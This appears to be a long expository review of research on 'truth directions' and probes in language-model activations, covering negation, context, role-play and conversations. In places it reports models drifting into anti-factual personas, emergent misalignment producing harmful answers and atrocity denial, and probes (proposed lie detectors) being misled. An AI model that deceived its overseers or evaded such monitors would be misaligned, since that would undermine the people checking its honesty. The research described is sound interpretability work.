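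Sutradhar and Roger used a version of the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's middle layers. In the original model, these words surfaced more often for false facts in the tag than for true ones. After training, they were as rare for a new false fact in the tag as for a true one. A model trained in the usual way on a single fact stopped showing these signs of doubt for that fact but still showed them for other falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger's model had seen each new claim only once, in the prompt, so repetition cannot be what removed the doubt. The effect depended mostly on the tag, since the same claims outside it still produced some signs of doubt. That looks like a mark attached to arbitrary content, although the model may only have learned not to check whatever is in the tag. Furthermore, the lens detects words of doubt, which are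 not the same as a low score along a truth direction.

Exposure also cannot explain a side effect of ordinary training on one false fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names, including invented ones such as "orrenite", were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, although those documents had not made "orrenite" any more familiar.

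In a further experiment by Slocum and colleagues, models saw a false claim repeatedly without coming to accept it. The models were again trained on conversations that repeated the claim, but this time the instructions said it was false and told the models to pretend otherwise. When the instructions were removed, the models no longer gave answers in line with the claim. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked less well, so the conversational format mattered. Slocum and colleagues' explanation is that the models learned to play a part without changing how they usually answer.

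Slocum and colleagues measured only these models' answers. A researcher could score the pretended claims along a truth direction fitted on the original model, as Kumar and colleagues did for their invented worlds. High scores would mean the direction registers exposure even when the model does not accept the claim. Low scores would mean exposure raises the score only when it also leads to acceptance.

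## Negated, embedded and compound statements

Someone who says "If Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia" doesn't claim that Paris is in Japan. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. In the 1960s the British philosopher Peter Geach used this distinction to argue that assertion can't be part of what a sentence means. The inference "If Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia; Paris is in Japan; so Paris is in Asia" is valid only if "Paris is in Japan" means the same thing both times. The speaker asserts those words only the second time, so the assertion must be something the speaker adds to the meaning of the words.

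When a statement stands alone, one score covers both its content and the whole sentence. In a longer sentence the two can differ, and a researcher can score them separately. The table gives the scores that each reading predicts, first at the word "Japan" and then at the full stop. The activation at "Japan" can reflect earlier words, such as "if", but not later ones.

| Sentence | Proposition reading | Attitude reading | Familiarity reading |
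|---|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that Paris is in Japan. | Low, then high if the direction covers denials | Low, then high | Low, then low |
| If Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia. | Low, then high if the direction covers conditionals | Low (high if supposing counts), then high | Low, then higher, because Japan and Asia are a usual pair |
| Paris is in Japan and Munich is in Germany. | Low, then low if the direction covers conjunctions | Low, then low | Low, then higher, because Munich and Germany are a usual pair |
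| Alice believes that Paris is in Japan. | Low, then near zero | Low, then near zero | Low, then low |

The last row assumes that the model knows nothing about Alice. Here "familiarity" means a match with stored pairings, the version that makes the clearest predictions.

The conditional in the table is an imperfect test because its second half contains a usual pair. "If Paris is in Japan, the Eiffel Tower is in Japan" would be better. A competent model should accept it, but pairing either Paris or the Eiffel Tower with Japan is unusual, so a high score at the full stop would be hard to explain by familiarity.

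If a truth direction encodes an attitude, we still need to know whose acceptance it marks. In "If Paris is in France, it is in Europe", the speaker doesn't assert that Paris is in France, but the model presumably accepts it. If the direction marks what the model accepts, the score at "France" should be as high as in the plain statement "Paris is in France". If it marks what the speaker asserts, the score should be lower.

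### Why probes fail on "not"

Researchers have studied negation the most. It is awkward because the clause and the sentence end at the same place in "Paris is not in Japan", so one activation has to represent both the content and its denial.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, small neural networks that take the activation at a statement's last word as input, on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. They trained the probes on statements about animals, companies, inventions and other topics, then tested them on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun" and on denials such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They later trained new probes with the affirmative scientific facts and 550 denials of statements about companies added to the training data.

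| Layer | Scientific facts | Denials | Denials, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the denials were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A probe that ignored "not" would get a denial wrong whenever it got the original statement right, so its accuracy would be about 18%. Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest that a probe might detect the property "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every denial false and get about half of them right. The actual accuracies lie between 18% and 50%, so the probes seem to have kept much of the original statement's score and only partly corrected for "not".

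The extra training helped surprisingly little, given that the probes had by then been through the affirmative version of every fact in the test.

Levinstein and Herrmann had no more success with the method of Burns and colleagues, which uses no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and penalises it by

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it satisfies both demands almost perfectly, and it has learned nothing about truth. This is roughly what happened. At the last layer the probe gave statements without a negation an average of 0.968 and their negations an average of 0.035, and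 its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of the two groups separately, but on these statements the precaution didn't work.

### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negation by proposing that truth involves two directions. In their model, the activation at the end of a statement is approximately

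a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. For a given truth value, the general direction t_G contributes equally to affirmative and negated statements, while the contribution of the polarity-sensitive direction t_P changes sign.

With made-up values of t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 1) and μ = (0, 0), four statements about Paris have these activations:

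| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score, probe trained on affirmatives | Score, probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | +4 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | +2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 2), which mixes the two directions and can't separate the true denial from the false one. For all four statements it is (2, 0), because the contributions of t_P cancel.

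The formula also explains how a probe can do worse than chance. In general, a difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements gives a true denial, relative to its topic's average, the score

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, this quantity is negative, and the probe classifies true denials as false and false denials as true. With t_P = (0, 2) in the example, "Paris is not in Japan" would score −6 and "Paris is not in France" would score +6.

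Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a classifier that uses two directions. A researcher first finds a direction that predicts truth across affirmative and negated statements, then a second that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The classifier combines the two scores, so the negation score can shift the boundary between true and false.

The product τp in the formula is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and negative for both statements about Japan. So t_P gives the truth of the clause without the "not", while t_G gives the truth of the whole sentence. Frege's distinction would lead us to look for these two quantities, and here both are present in the same activation.

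The familiarity reading can explain t_P just as well, because the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark describe is the same with or without "not". It cannot explain t_G in this way, because t_G rises with "Paris is not in Japan" and falls with "Paris is not in France". Of the two directions, then, only t_G counts against familiarity. A researcher could test whether t_P itself reflects the truth of the clause by using sums such as "Thirty-seven plus fifteen is not fifty-two", which are rarely stock phrases.

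### The balance changes with depth and with the model

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that their relative importance changes. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P.

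The probes also behaved this way. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that it ranked nearly every false negated sentence above every true one. It classified the negated sentences well in deeper layers. Marks and Tegmark had already compared the directions separating true from false for city statements and for their negations in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The two directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers, and finally aligned. In the formula, these directions are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. They are opposite when t_P is much longer than t_G, perpendicular when the lengths are equal, and align as t_P shrinks.

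Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. This is true of the equal balance at layer 12, but the formula also fits the other stages, with different lengths for the two directions.

Model size also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated statements on the same topic, such as cities, chemical symbols or inventors.

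| Models | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues infer that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models. Four kinds of probe, ranging from the difference of means to a small neural network, gave nearly the same results from the 13-billion-parameter chat model upward. This supports the inference, because a fault in one training method should not appear in all four. Bao and colleagues also tested probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, these probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained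 model, so the probes were not creating the separation themselves.

However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which only requires doing better than chance. They also used a single layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, or layer 13 for the instruction-tuned version, about where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched. The model might have done better on negation a few layers later, so part of the apparent difference between models could come from the layer at which each one completes the shift from t_P to t_G.

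### Is the general direction one feature?

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, so its failure on negated statements doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues argue for the same interpretation of failed transfers more broadly. But t_G may still not be a single feature of the model. Averaging over affirmative and negated statements cancels whatever changes sign with "not", but doesn't remove anything that would change sign under some other condition.

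Suppose a model had another direction whose contribution is positive for truths in English and negative for truths in French. A probe trained only on English could not distinguish this direction from part of t_G, just as a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish t_P from truth. The resulting probe would work on new topics in English but fail in French. Each successful transfer to a new kind of sentence rules out one such possibility, but no finite number of transfers rules out all of them. The attitude reading also needs t_G to transfer to sentences that contain a clause without asserting it.

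*The Confidence Manifold*, which studies activations that distinguish correct from incorrect assertions in nine models, adds some reason to doubt that there is only one feature. The useful signal occupied three to eight dimensions, and adding more made classification worse. No curved boundary did better than a flat one. A flat boundary always has a single direction perpendicular to it, so a researcher will obtain one truth direction whether the model uses one underlying feature or eight.

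### Sentences joined by "and" or "or"

Bao and colleagues also trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe transferred, though they did notably better with "and" than with "or" on three of the topics.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probe can score well on compound statements while reading only the last half. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" statements, each half is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement is true half the time. A probe that reads only the last half is right whenever that half is false (29% of the time) and whenever both halves are true (50%), so its accuracy is 79%. The same calculation gives 79% for "or" statements.

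Adding up the scores of the two halves does better still. Every true "and" sentence has two true halves and every false one has at most one, so the sum ranks them perfectly. It also ranks "or" sentences perfectly, because true ones have at least one true half and false ones have none. A model that adds up the halves and never applies the connective can therefore get a high AUROC on either set. The decisive cases have one true half and one false half. "It is the case both that Paris is in Japan and that Munich is in Germany" should score low, and the same sentence with "either" and "or" should score high.

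In the work described earlier, Li, Patil and Rawlins could decode the truth of a compound statement separately from the truth of each half.

Scoring an inner clause also depends on choosing the right token. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2 models tend to gather information about a clause at the punctuation that ends it, so the comma in "If Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia" would be a natural place to score the first clause. But their 70-billion-parameter model did this for sentences about cities and not for those about Spanish words, so the absence of a score at the comma would not show that the model had formed no judgment about the clause.

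### Conditionals, reports and Moore's paradox

None of these studies scored a conditional or a report of someone's belief, which are the cases where Frege's distinction matters most. Their tests cover "not", "and" and "or". The nearest thing to a report comes from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which includes sentences of the form 'Saying that "…" is correct' or 'incorrect'. The speaker mentions the quoted statement without asserting it. But "correct" and "incorrect" settle whether the quoted statement is true, so the sentence works much like an affirmation or a denial. "Alice believes that Paris is in Japan" leaves that question open and makes a claim about Alice instead. Success on the one kind of sentence therefore doesn't guarantee success on the other. (Earlier sentences can also set up a supposition, which raises questions about context as well as grammar.)

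Language models seem to distinguish content from assertion in their answers. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true together, but asserting them together is absurd, because a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it. The absurdity goes away if she is only reading the first half aloud.

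Zheng and colleagues found that models accepted a pupil's remark "but I don't believe that" far more often when she added it after reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet than when she asserted the whole sentence. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the worksheet setting raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models' written reasoning suggested that they recalled the paradox and applied its known rules, and the researchers found that they did not work out the absurdity by thinking about what the speaker believes.

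The experiment measured answers, not activations, so it doesn't show that any direction marks assertion, but it suggests a test. If the context establishes that it is raining and that Robin doesn't believe it, Robin's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is true, but Robin can't properly assert it. The sentence should score high on a direction that marks what the model accepts as true and low on one that marks proper or approved speech, which some of the ethical examples of Ying and colleagues might have favoured.

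### Sentences about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that no probe can match truth exactly, however good its training data. The counterexample is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the probe's verdict is TRUE, the sentence is false, and if the verdict is FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. It also applies to nonlinear probes, since it requires only that the language can describe the probe and its verdicts.

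Jansma also tried the sentences on a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and its only errors were on arithmetic. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences were scattered with no evident pattern. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone did not cause the scatter.

One possible escape from the liar paradox is to let truth come in degrees from 0 to 1. If "This sentence is not true" has the value x, it must also have the value 1 − x, so x = 1/2 and the paradox disappears. But the paradox returns with "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0. Jansma notes that the escape works only if the language excludes claims like this one, which jump from true to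 false at an exact score.

The argument is sound against the claim that a probe could detect truth perfectly, but it has much less force if the probe's target is what the model believes. Suppose a probe's verdict is TRUE when the model accepts a sentence and FALSE otherwise, and the model is given Jansma's sentence about that probe. If the model accepts the sentence, the verdict is TRUE and the sentence is false, so the probe has correctly detected the model's false belief. If the model doesn't accept it, the verdict is FALSE and the sentence is true, so the probe has correctly detected that the model doesn't accept a true sentence.

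The sentence still poses a difficulty for such a probe because it amounts to "The model does not accept this sentence", which resembles Moore's paradox. A model that worked this out would have a reason to reject the sentence whenever it accepted it, and to accept it whenever it didn't. It might never settle, leaving no stable belief for the probe to measure. This problem is limited to a few peculiar sentences and doesn't affect the score for "Paris is in France".

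If the direction represents belief, we should expect it to depart from the truth sometimes. Besides the conditions on information and use, Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a third from Harding, that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it. A direction that could never be wrong about the world would fail this condition.

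## Whose belief the score follows: context, role-play and conversation

When a truth direction's score departs from the truth, it may still match somebody's belief. Language models continue text by and about many people, so the score could follow what the model itself accepts as an assistant, what a persona it is playing accepts, or what a speaker described in the text accepts. It could also follow a premise that the text takes for granted and the model goes along with, even if nobody believes it. "Paris is in France" would score as true under all of these possibilities, so researchers need statements that would score differently under each.

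### A search without labels

The question of whose belief a score follows came up early, with a method that uses no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to recover what a model knows even when it writes something false. They looked for a direction that follows the same logical rules as truth, because people can't reliably label answers to questions they get wrong or can't check. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that this method, contrast-consistent search, fails on negated statements.

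Here the pairs come from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", with x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". Burns and colleagues subtracted each group's average activation, so that the last word alone no longer separated the two. The penalty is the square of the gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, plus the square of the smaller probability. The trained probe answers a question with

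p(yes) = ½ [p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)].

If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text, the penalty is (−0.1)² + 0.2² = 0.05 and the probability of "yes" is 0.85. The penalty does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In a further test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, which should lead a model to imitate the errors. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1%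 to 83.8%, so the direction it found seemed to mark what the model took to be true rather than the answers it was imitating.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalty can't single out knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe that gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text has the penalty

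(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

which is the best possible. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute h, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead introduced an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative, the probes recovered her opinion rather than the tone of the review. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

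Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not have tracked Alice's belief. The prompt contained "Alice thinks it is positive" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the direction might only encode whether the two words match. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. In its examples, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes were then tested on a text she had not yet classified. Nearly half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values. Alice's answer was also the likely continuation of the text, so the direction could still have followed probability instead of anyone's opinion.

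*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their last word, but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Labels help here, because a probe that has to match them can't sort prompts by a random word. But labels on plain statements don't distinguish the model's view from Alice's unless Alice gets some of the statements wrong.

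### Premises that the text takes for granted

A text can state a premise and have the model judge what follows from it without assigning the model a character. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measured how such a premise changes the score of a later statement. Some pairs came from school science, where the model may already have learned an answer. One premise was that December is during the winter for New York, and the later statement gave "December" or "June" as the month with the shortest period of daylight. Other pairs described a picture that was not given to the model. For example, the premise was that four children are playing in some water, and the later statement was that the children are wet.

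Each premise ended in "is correct" or "is incorrect". The table gives the average probability of truth that a logistic regression probe, trained without premises, assigned to the later statement. The model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

| Premise | Science, premise supports the statement | Science, premise contradicts it | Picture, premise supports the statement | Picture, premise contradicts it |
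|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both kinds together) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "… is correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| "… is incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

If the score depended only on the model's own view of a science premise, it would be the same whether the text affirmed or denied that premise. If it depended only on what the text asserts, denying a supporting premise should not raise it above 0.50. The observed score of 0.59 lies between 0.50 and 0.78, closer to the value expected if only the text mattered. In another model, OLMo, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version relied more on the text than those of the version it was compared with.

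The results for pictures are harder to explain in terms of acceptance. The model can't see the picture, so it can have no belief about what it shows, yet denying that children were playing in water raised the score of "the children are wet" as much as affirming it. A direction that tracks association would behave this way. Part of the effect may come from the dataset, because the label can often be guessed from the later statement alone. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters changed the score about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error on the science questions.

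The researchers then moved the activation of an affirmed premise towards the false end of the direction in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and scored the later statement along the same direction. Statements that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements that it contradicted became more probable. Marks and Tegmark had shown that pushing a statement along the direction changes the model's verdict on that statement. This experiment shows that the push also affects what the model infers from the statement, an effect that would be expected equally of a belief and of a supposition.

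Context might also change the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before the false response from the one just before the true response. If v is this difference without the passage and v′ is the difference with it, the angle θ between them satisfies

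cos θ = (v · v′) / (|v| |v′|).

In early layers, v and v′ were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them then fell sharply, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models, and afterwards stayed flat or rose. It never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it.

A moderate angle is compatible with context leaving the kind of acceptance unchanged, although it might suggest a different kind. A probe pointing along v scores the true response above the false one by v · v′, which is positive whenever θ is below 90°. Ying and colleagues had also found that angles predict poorly how well probes transfer. Each difference also includes whatever distinguishes an instruction to support from an instruction to refute, and Adarsh and colleagues ran no interventions. False responses scoring above true ones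 would be stronger evidence that context changes the kind of acceptance.

### What a character in a story believes

A story can make a sentence true while one of its characters believes the opposite. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories of this kind in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. After the story comes a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." If Noor missed the swap, this sentence is true in the story, but she believes it is false.

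Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. Probes on many heads could predict whether the sentence was true in the story. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads carried both pieces of information.

They then steered the model along the direction for sentences that are false in the story but that the character believes. On questions about what a mistaken character believes, accuracy rose from 33% to 66%, while steering along a random direction left it at 33%. The same steering raised accuracy from 22% to 44% on a task with a different structure, where the model had to infer a mistaken character's belief from an action. But on that task, accuracy for characters who were *not* mistaken fell from 91% to 61%, so some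 of the gain may be a general shift towards attributing mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes the steering results as evidence that the represented beliefs affect behaviour, but warns that models' success on such tests is brittle under simple changes of format.

The model could accept that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk in the same way as it accepts that the pitcher contains almond milk. Noor's belief would then be part of the content the model accepts, and a probe for that belief wouldn't have to mark a separate attitude. The experiment shows that a score for one sentence can track either the facts of the story or a character's view of them, depending on the labels used in training.

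### Scores that reverse during a conversation

In a conversation, the model is itself one of the speakers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3, a Google model, in its 27-billion-parameter version. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each of the two answers filled in, and scored the activation over "Yes" or "No". Their measure was

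margin = Σ [score(question, true answer) − score(question, false answer)],

which is positive when the true answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, followed by two examples. On new science questions, the false answers then scored higher than the true ones. They suspected that the direction marked the answer the model ought to give, which is normally the true one. They trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, labelled by the actual facts, so that the game would no longer reverse its scores.

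The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Other models had produced these conversations, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had taken part. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. The scores also reversed when the researchers had a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself.

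In a third conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the representations fit whatever role the model is playing. It would be odd to say that its beliefs changed with every message. Exposure to strange claims alone doesn't explain the reversals, because stories had much less effect. Gemma's scores hardly moved after it had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun.

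The conversations about consciousness are hard to interpret because "Do you experience qualia?" may be about the character and not about Gemma, so the question's meaning could change without any change in the model's attitude. This objection applies less to claims about chakras. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Such reversals mean that a lie detector could give a misleading score for a model following an anti-factual persona.

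Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether the score follows what the role accepts or what the model is now likely to say. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared four measures that people use for a model's confidence in an answer. The first three are the confidence the model states, the probability of the answer's words, and P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The fourth is a probe that Tran trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged as the conversation continued. The table gives the average change in each measure when Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions again after a message from the user.

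| User's message | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Disputes the answer and offers a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Disputes the answer and offers the correct one | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

The probe's score rose when the model was asked to answer again and switched to the correct answer, but it also rose for 79 of the 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. Repeating an answer might make the model more committed to it, which should raise the score of a direction that marks acceptance. On the repeated wrong answers, the probe's score rose by 0.38 but P(True) rose by only 0.01, so the two can't both measure how firmly the model accepts what it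 says.

The result holds for only some models. Tran retested the probe on questions it had not trained on. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score for repeated wrong answers rose by 0.32 on average. No probe trained on shuffled labels matched this rise, which rules out a general drift in the activations as the cause. The average rise was 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, and the effect was unreliable or reversed in four other models. Changes in the score were only weakly related to changes in the probability of the words, so the score doesn't just measure fluency.

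### Playing Darwin

When a model openly plays a historical character, its own view is easier to separate from the role than in a drifting conversation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Qwen3-8B play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A score that follows present-day truth should be low for both sets, while a score that follows the character should be high only for the claims the character accepts.

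Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in four ways. They described the character in the system prompt, gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the character, or fine-tuned copies of the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The deepest method, open character training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, then trains it further on the character's reflections about itself.

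They compared these personas with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. Their main example was the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on bad medical advice, which gave harmful answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none before the training.

The probes came from the true and false statements of Marks and Tegmark. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. To compare the probes, they put the scores on a common scale,

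calibrated score = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F),

where s is a claim's score, and m_F and m_T are the average scores of the false and true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 on this scale and a typical truth scores 1. The lift is the calibrated score after training minus the score before.

They also tested how firmly the model held a claim. They wrote the claim into the model's side of the conversation and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

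| Training | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on the 300 answers, the model gave its name, era and occupation in character 98% of the time, yet the score for the character's false beliefs hardly rose. These beliefs ended at 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for claims accepted both in the character's era and today. When challenged, the model often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. It appears to be playing a role without changing its own view.

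The score did respond to the character a little. Under both the system prompt and the fine-tuning, a persona lowered scores less for claims the character would accept than for claims it would reject. This held for all 15 characters. The fine-tuned model's behaviour followed the same pattern, as it defended 14% of the falsehoods its character would accept but only 0.5% of those its character would reject. Individual scores also predicted which claims the model would defend. The rate rose from about 7% for claims with scores one standard deviation below average to about 27% for those one standard deviation above.

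The comparison with emergent misalignment needs care because the two figures come from different claims. The lift of +0.28 comes from denials of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them, whereas the 56% covers 390 false claims of thirteen kinds. Praise for a dictator is also partly a value judgment, so a rise in its score might reflect approval more than belief. But denying a documented atrocity is a factual error, and scores for denials rose strongly too. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap, because the misaligned models still had larger lifts than characters that Sturgeon and colleagues trained with the same method and number of examples.

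They acknowledge that their probes may track "coherence or the likelihood of a statement appearing" instead of belief. Likelihood explains the persona results poorly, because training a model to talk like Darwin should make Darwin's errors more likely without making them true for the model, and the scores barely moved. It explains emergent misalignment better, because emergent misalignment could make hateful text more probable in general. The model's willingness to defend the claims and reason from them is some evidence that it accepts them, but for some kinds of harmful claim, its behaviour changed a great deal while the score changed little.

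Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would accept from those the character would reject. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The truth probe gave the two kinds of claim similar average scores, −1.10 and −0.97, so it was not simply detecting what the character would say. The new probe might not detect the character's opinions either, because outdated theories and invented claims may differ in ways that a classifier can pick up without any representation of Darwin.

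### One attitude or several

These results have two possible explanations. The direction may mark a single attitude of acceptance, with context changing what it applies to. After a description of a picture, "the children are wet" is a claim about that picture, and after a story, a sentence may be a claim about the story. Alternatively, a model may have several signals of acceptance, such as one for its default beliefs and one for the speaker it is currently playing. The signals would match on plain statements, so an ordinary probe would learn a direction that combines them.

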